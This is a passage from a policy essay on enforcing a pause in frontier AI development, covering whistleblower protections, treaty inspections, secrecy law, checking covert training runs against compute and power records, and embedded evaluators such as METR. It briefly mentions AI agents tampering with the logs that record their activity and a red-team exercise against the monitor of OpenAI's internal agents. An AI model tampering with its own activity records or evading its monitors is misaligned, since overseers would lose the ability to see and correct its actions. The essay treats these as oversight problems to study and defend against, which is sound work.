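A bigger problem is that the scientist may not be on the list of people to send, because a state that hides a laboratory will also hide who works there. Baker and colleagues suggest finding missing people through their publications and social media. Rotblat similarly wanted scientific organisations to keep a register of experts and notice when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. That might reveal that a well-known researcher had moved into secret work, but it would not catch a recent graduate who had never published.

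Even if the scientist meets an inspector, she may not know that the run is forbidden. The inspector could let her read what her government has declared about her work, on a computer whose screen neither the inspector nor her government's representative can see. If the declaration was false, she would only have to say so, without handing over code or model weights. The two sides would agree beforehand on what inspectors could ask. These limits should reduce the fear of spying, especially since staff could tell their government if an inspector went too far.

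An insider's report would go to the treaty's technical body, but the draft treaty seems to have a serious flaw. One paragraph requires the body to protect her identity, while another requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Her own government could therefore demand to read her report. Both countries would reasonably want to check compliance themselves, but the treaty would need an explicit exception for anything that could identify a whistleblower.

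Even if an insider's name stayed secret, her government might work out who she was. If 50 people visited the inspectors in one month and the inspectors searched her laboratory the next, security officers would focus on the visitors who worked there. The inspectors could search several other sites first to disguise their source, but the training run would continue in the meantime.

Her government might also be able to block the search. The draft allows challenge inspections, which are searches of suspected sites at short notice, only if the treaty's Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and the inspection article makes no exception for a member under suspicion. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's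 council votes to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. No country has ever used the convention's procedure, according to Scher, so it is unclear how well it would work.

### Rewards and false reports

Scher wants strong incentives for whistleblowers and points to the SEC, which has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. But the SEC funds these awards from the penalties it collects, and a state that breaks a treaty may never pay a penalty. Portnoy also doubted that anyone could deliver a reward to an informant whose government was hostile.

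Scher and colleagues warn that rewards might look like paying citizens to defect. This is a good reason for a rival government not to pay whistleblowers directly, because prosecutors could portray even a sincere one as a mercenary. Payments from an international fund with the same rules for every country would look less like bribes. The fund could also limit payments to lost salary and pension, which would be easier to defend than Szilard's million dollars.

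Rewards can also attract liars, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can independently confirm the report. Rotblat wanted inspectors to disregard anonymous reports and perhaps to punish people who lied deliberately. But disregarding anonymous reports would force the insiders in most danger to identify themselves to be heard. It seems better to treat an anonymous report as a reason to investigate, though not as proof.

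Governments could plant false reports too. A state breaking the pause might flood the inspectors with them to hide a true one, and a rival might invent a breach to get inspectors into a sensitive military site. The draft treaty normally allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If inspectors received 1,000 reports about one country in a year, they could normally follow up at most 2% of them this way.

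Portnoy found some reassurance in the record of the European Commission of Human Rights. By 1970 it had received more than 4,600 applications from individuals and groups, and had rejected about 95% of them without needing a response from the government concerned. For arms control, he suggested that a rival power first compare each report with its own intelligence. That could show that a reported missile factory didn't exist, but satellite images would be little help in checking a report about research in an ordinary office.

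### Getting the family out

The draft treaty's promise of asylum helps a scientist only if she can leave her country. The Refugee Convention covers people who are already abroad and have a well-founded fear of persecution, and Scher and colleagues think it may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to cover AI whistleblowers. They also cite two American laws as precedents, which made it easier to enter the United States but could not make another government let someone leave. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors and close relatives a year, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

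Szilard imagined offices where an informant could arrive with their family, make a statement and receive asylum. An office with the legal status of an embassy might keep them safe, but they would still need the host government's permission to reach the airport. The Chinese physicist Fang Lizhi and his wife took refuge in the American embassy in Beijing in June 1989, and China did not let them leave the country for more than a year.

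Asylum for an insider's spouse and children still leaves parents, siblings and friends behind. The draft treaty forbids retaliation against them, but a government can deny someone a promotion or a passport without admitting why. Many insiders would probably be safer if they could report anonymously and stay where they were.

### What happened when inspectors asked for interviews

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, but only with the inspected state's representatives present, who can object to questions they consider irrelevant. The draft AI treaty would likewise let a researcher's home state oversee interviews. Oversight could stop inspectors from bullying or recruiting people, and the interviews might still expose contradictions. But few scientists would reveal a state secret in front of an official from their own government.

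The UN tried to keep that official out of interviews in Iraq. In November 2002 the Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview anyone in private, inside or outside the country, and to help interviewees and their families travel abroad. Hans Blix, who led one of the two inspection teams, was reluctant to take people out of Iraq and said his organisation was not a defection agency. An Iraqi physicist, Faleh Hassan, complained publicly that an American inspector had offered to arrange medical treatment abroad for his wife so that he could leave with her.

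Many scientists refused to talk without a witness or a tape recorder. By 7 March 2003 Blix's team had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix told the Security Council that it was difficult to rule out undue influence inside Iraq and that he would soon request interviews abroad. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, before his team had held any interviews abroad.

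Iraq turned out not to have the stockpiles that the inspectors were looking for. Scientists who denied that the stockpiles existed were generally telling the truth, but outsiders had little reason to trust people who seemed too frightened to speak freely. A state that keeps its promises therefore also benefits from letting its scientists talk in private, because it may otherwise be unable to prove its innocence.

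Iraqi scientists also had to decide individually whether to accept an interview, so anyone who agreed attracted attention. The compulsory visits that Baker and colleagues propose would avoid this, at least for people on the list.

### Leaders' orders and signed statements

Scher suggests that national leaders publicly declare secret AI development a serious offence, even when a superior orders it, and encourage staff to report it. The model is a 1973 instruction in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter. Their answers filled hundreds of pages. But they reported to the CIA itself, and the public learned of the abuses only when a newspaper exposed them at the end of 1974.

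A president who had secretly ordered a forbidden run could issue the same declaration without meaning it. The run's managers would still have to explain to their staff why the president's public order did not apply to them, and some staff might only then realise that they were breaking the pause.

A treaty could also require state laboratories to submit Scher's compliance statements, each signed by several employees. The precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's financial reports and sets criminal penalties for false statements. The threat of prosecution would not work in a state programme, because a government is unlikely to prosecute officials for a lie it told them to sign.

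However, an honest official could raise the alarm fairly safely by refusing to sign the statements. She would not disclose any classified information by refusing, but the inspectors would know whom to interview. Her managers would probably try to replace her with someone more cooperative, so the inspectors would need to ask to speak to anyone who stopped signing.

### What secrecy law would have to allow

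The treaty would offer the scientist little protection if her country's own law still made it a crime to report the run. In the United States, ratifying the treaty might not be enough, because American courts often won't enforce a treaty until Congress has passed a law to implement it. To make the promise credible, Congress would need to:

- authorise the inspectors to receive classified information about a breach, including information from secret compartments, so that telling them would not violate the Espionage Act or the separate ban on giving secrets to foreign governments
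- protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach but turn out to be wrong
- let them challenge a dismissal or the loss of a security clearance in court
- limit the exception to what inspectors need to find the breach, such as its location, size and dates, and keep model weights, technical methods and the names of intelligence sources secret.

American staff with security clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement that already mentions their right to report to Congress and inspectors general. The government could add the treaty's inspectors to this agreement, so that every employee would know about the new right before seeing anything secret. Bohn proposed that governments publicise the law for much the same reason.

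Britain's Official Secrets Act forbids intelligence officers from disclosing information without authority, so ministers might be able to authorise reports to the inspectors in advance. But ministers could withdraw that permission, and an Act of Parliament allowing the reports would be harder to reverse.

China would have to change its state-secrets and criminal laws, exempt these disclosures from citizens' duty to report suspected espionage, and lift its travel restrictions for people seeking asylum under the treaty. Even then, a scientist who reported would depend on courts that the Communist Party controls. Rotblat accepted that inspectors would have to be much more vigilant in undemocratic countries, though he expected some scientists there to have a social conscience too.

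Rotblat also argued that other states could treat a country's refusal to join such a treaty as a sign that it meant to build the weapon. For AI, refusal would be weak evidence, because a government might reject the whistleblower clause only to protect unrelated military secrets. A narrower exception to secrecy law would make that justification less convincing.

Scientists would also want evidence that the law worked before they trusted it. Portnoy proposed that inspectors test the postal system by sending themselves letters from across the country, and treat any interference as evidence of a violation. Inspectors could test an AI treaty by asking to see particular scientists at short notice. They would check whether the scientists arrived, and whether they still had their jobs and clearances a year later. They would also notice if someone who had reported a breach missed her next meeting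 with them.

A later government could still repeal the law. The US Constitution forbids punishing someone for an act that was legal at the time, so an American scientist should be safe from prosecution for a report she made before the repeal. Her clearance and career would be less secure, unless the treaty required the new government to keep protecting everyone who had reported under the old law.

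## What must happen after a disclosure for a pause to be enforced?

An insider who exposes a violation of a pause needs others to enforce the pause. Someone has to confirm her account, and someone with power over the company or government has to respond before the forbidden work succeeds.

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tells California's attorney general that a paused training run restarted nine days ago and is using 20,000 of her company's chips, but the company denies everything.

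### Confirming the story

In the invented example earlier, an engineer's report of a broken pause was about as likely to be false as true. Suppose investigators then find a large block of chip use that the company can't explain. If such a finding is ten times as likely at a cheating company as at an honest one, the odds that the engineer is right rise from about one to one to about ten to one, or a probability of about 91%. A second engineer's report can also raise the odds if he describes something he saw himself, but it adds little if both engineers are repeating the same rumour.

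A large training run is fairly easy to check because it uses resources that people measure. Running 20,000 chips for nine days takes 4.3 million chip-hours, worth nearly $9 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the run would account for 28 megawatts of the site's power. The company could say that the chips were serving customers, but then its billing records should show enough requests to keep 20,000 chips busy. To hide the run, it would have to falsify the job logs, power readings and customer accounts so that they all matched. Research on eight chips would not stand out in these records, so investigators would depend much more on witnesses and internal messages.

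AI agents could also tamper with the logs. METR's *Updates* page summarises an October 2026 article arguing that companies should treat the tools that record their agents' activity as security-critical.

An engineer who reports covert AI development can help most by giving investigators the job's name, the cluster it ran on and the dates. Investigators can then demand the logs from the company, so she doesn't have to copy files and the company can't as easily call the logs forgeries.

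### Who can get the records

California's attorney general can issue subpoenas before filing a lawsuit, but a company can resist them for a long time. In November 2019 the state asked a judge to make Facebook comply with subpoenas in an investigation that had begun the year before. The SEC and congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, and a company's directors can ask for records without one. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider will have its own usage records, which the company can't edit.

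Foreign legislators have less power over an American company. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Commons obtained internal Facebook documents only because a businessman who had copies happened to visit London, where officials could compel him to hand them over.

Another government can compare an insider's account with satellite images, chip sales and intercepted messages, but it can't subpoena the accused state and needs that state's permission to see the programme's logs. In 1992 international inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had good evidence that the declaration was false but couldn't establish how much plutonium North Korea had not declared.

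### What governments can do to a company

If the records confirm the engineer's story and the company's published framework included the pause, the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't specify whether each day of training would be a separate violation, and it has no provision on orders to stop a run. The attorney general could ask a court for such an order under California's general law on unfair business practices, which covers conduct that other laws forbid, but this use of the law seems untested. A judge can grant a temporary order within days, fast enough even for a six-week pause. The company might then amend its framework to permit the run.

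California's Office of Emergency Services has even less power. Companies must send it reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But SB 53 doesn't let the office search a data centre or fine anyone. A restarted run isn't in itself a critical safety incident, so the company might not have to report it.

The federal government can act faster when it wants to. Its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but did not stop it from training new ones. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the record of a written question, shows that a power to halt development was at least under discussion by November. David Reed, a British MP, asked whether the foreign secretary had discussed proposals for such a power with his American counterparts. The minister's reply on 3 December did not address the proposals.

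Forcing a company to give up its secret model would probably deter it more than a fine. The Federal Trade Commission set a small precedent in 2021 when it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting a secretly trained model would remove much of the gain from cheating, though the researchers would still remember what they had learned.

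### Boards, investors and rivals

A board can stop a training run and dismiss the chief executive without proving that anyone broke a law. But its power depends on the staff accepting its decision. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, nearly all the employees threatened to leave. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent has been able to halt a model's release. Halting a release wouldn't stop the company from training a model and using it only internally.

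Investors can sue if the company misled them, or refuse to provide more money. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value within two trading days of its emissions scandal breaking, because shareholders expected fines, recalls and angry customers. An AI company's investors might instead be pleased that it had gained a lead.

Rivals have a stronger motive to respond. If they resume training, the cheater's lead may stop growing but won't disappear. A company that trained secretly for nine weeks could still be about nine weeks ahead of competitors who restarted on the day it was exposed. The pause would also be over for everyone. A better agreement might let the other companies train for as long as the cheater had, and then restore the pause. The companies would struggle to arrange this alone because some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support,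 as Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

### When a state is caught

The United States tried protest, sanctions and finally an arms race after it concluded that Russia had broken the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American officials publicly accused Russia in July 2014 and protested for the next few years. In December 2017 they restricted exports to two Russian companies involved with the disputed missile. Russia denied the breach and kept the missile. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, and 16 days later it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

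An AI pause could collapse much faster, because a state with working data centres could restart training within days. Sanctions would also be hard to organise against the United States and China, the countries that matter most, because both can veto them in the UN Security Council, unlike Iraq, Iran and North Korea. The two countries could still hurt each other directly by withholding chips or rare earths, but they have already done this for other reasons, so the threat may have less force. A government might also protest only in private because it wants something else from the cheater, as Britain and the United States did after they learned about Biopreparat.

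### Why exposure alone deters little

In his 1961 essay *After Detection—What?*, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that the prospect of detection deters a government only if it expects to lose more from the response than it would gain by cheating.

Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance of exposure, r the chance of a serious response after exposure, and L the loss that response would cause the cheater. Cheating stops being worthwhile when p × r × L is greater than G. The table's chances of exposure over half a year come from the earlier leak model. The other numbers are invented.

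| Project | Chance of exposure | Chance of a serious response | Loss needed to cancel out a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 informed people at a company | 86% | 80% | $1.5 billion |
| 200 informed people at a company | 86% | 10% | $11.6 billion |
| 20 informed people at a company | 18% | 80% | $6.9 billion |
| 200 informed people in a state programme | 5% | 10% | $200 billion |

With these numbers, a company would risk more by running a small project under a reliable regulator than a large, leaky one under a regulator that rarely acts. Even if exposure and punishment were certain, California would have to prove 1,000 separate violations of SB 53 to cancel out a $1 billion gain. Executives may also care about their reputations or keeping their staff, so the deterrent is probably stronger than the fines alone.

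### Evaluators who are already inside

After a leak, an outside investigator may spend weeks learning which records exist. An evaluator embedded in the company should already know, and could check an employee's account the same day. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Their role would include checking whether the company kept its safety commitments, and he called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

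The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its signatories included the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment
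2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers requires a company to pause. An evaluator who discovered a broken pause would report it to the board committee, which might already know. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays Newsweek's commentary, which doubted that morality was a good way to regulate corporate boardrooms. A public signature makes it more embarrassing for a company to refuse an evaluator, but nobody can sue the company for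 breaking a moral obligation.

### What METR was allowed to see and say

The evaluators arrived at Anthropic in October. They came from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic was working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

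Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes noted that it could require some redactions. Both descriptions fit METR's first big publication under high access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any of its findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

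Even with those limits, METR could contradict Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. It then wrote in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk was low.

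It is less clear whether METR could announce that Anthropic had secretly started its delayed pretraining run. Under the terms of the October assessment, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which would include the start of a secret run. METR might be able to say only that Anthropic had removed something important, which would alert people but leave them to guess what had happened. Anthropic says its redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers. A start date would hardly help them, but a company that had just broken a promise might interpret its rights more broadly. One sentence in the contract could settle this by letting evaluators publish the existence, date and size of any breach.

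Access at OpenAI has been narrower. One person from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. On 22 October, METR published a report on the weaknesses they found. Earlier that month, OpenAI had dismissed the employee who was its technical contact for METR. Before the autumn agreements, METR also ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it helped negotiate the agreements for that pilot.

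### Who can make the evaluators leave?

The law requires a bank to let its government supervisors in. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges wrote this in September, before the six evaluators arrived, but they still depend on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic has refused an outside tester before. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

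Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive losing a company's goodwill, but it couldn't do this work without access. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

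METR wrote in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the pilot and made it slower to contest redactions. It had offered the companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them drop out without an announcement. That may be a reasonable way to persuade four competitors to try something new, but it would be a poor rule during a pause, when removing an evaluator is a warning sign. Evaluators could instead publish a short weekly statement confirming that they still had full access, so that outsiders would notice if the statements stopped.

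Amodei's legislative proposals would include embedded evaluators. A law could stop a company from removing them at will, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

### Should the evidence stay secret?

Anthropic argues that some of what its evaluators see could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. This is a serious argument during a pause, because a published method for speeding up AI research would also help developers who had not agreed to stop. Sharing secrets with evaluators is also risky. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach its internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about an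 unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer people at METR who could confirm a breach of the pause.

Secrecy also makes it hard for others to check the evaluators. When a House of Commons committee asked for METR's unredacted report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the committee would keep the report confidential, so a reason not to publish it did not justify withholding it from them. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

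Byrne has the better argument, at least if his committee can keep information confidential. The dispute is harder to resolve for a pause, because Anthropic most wants to protect computing records, which are also what an outsider most needs to confirm a breach. Showing the records to a few officials would be a sensible compromise.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence. A pause is easier to verify in one respect, because an evaluator with the logs can tell whether a run started in December without judging how dangerous it was. Verifying Anthropic's 14-day wait would require more judgement, because someone would have to decide which research counts as capabilities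 research.

### Inspectors at a secret site

States have accepted resident inspectors before. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk from 1988, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They checked what left the gates and saw little of the work inside. A trained model can be sent out of a data centre over a cable, so inspectors of an AI programme would have to be much closer to the chips. But unlike METR, the inspectors at Votkinsk had hosts who could not send them home for good without openly breaking a treaty.

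A classified AI programme could admit evaluators with security clearances, who might see as much as METR does at Anthropic. In the United States they would have to sign the same nondisclosure agreement as the staff, so they too could lawfully report a breach only within the American government.
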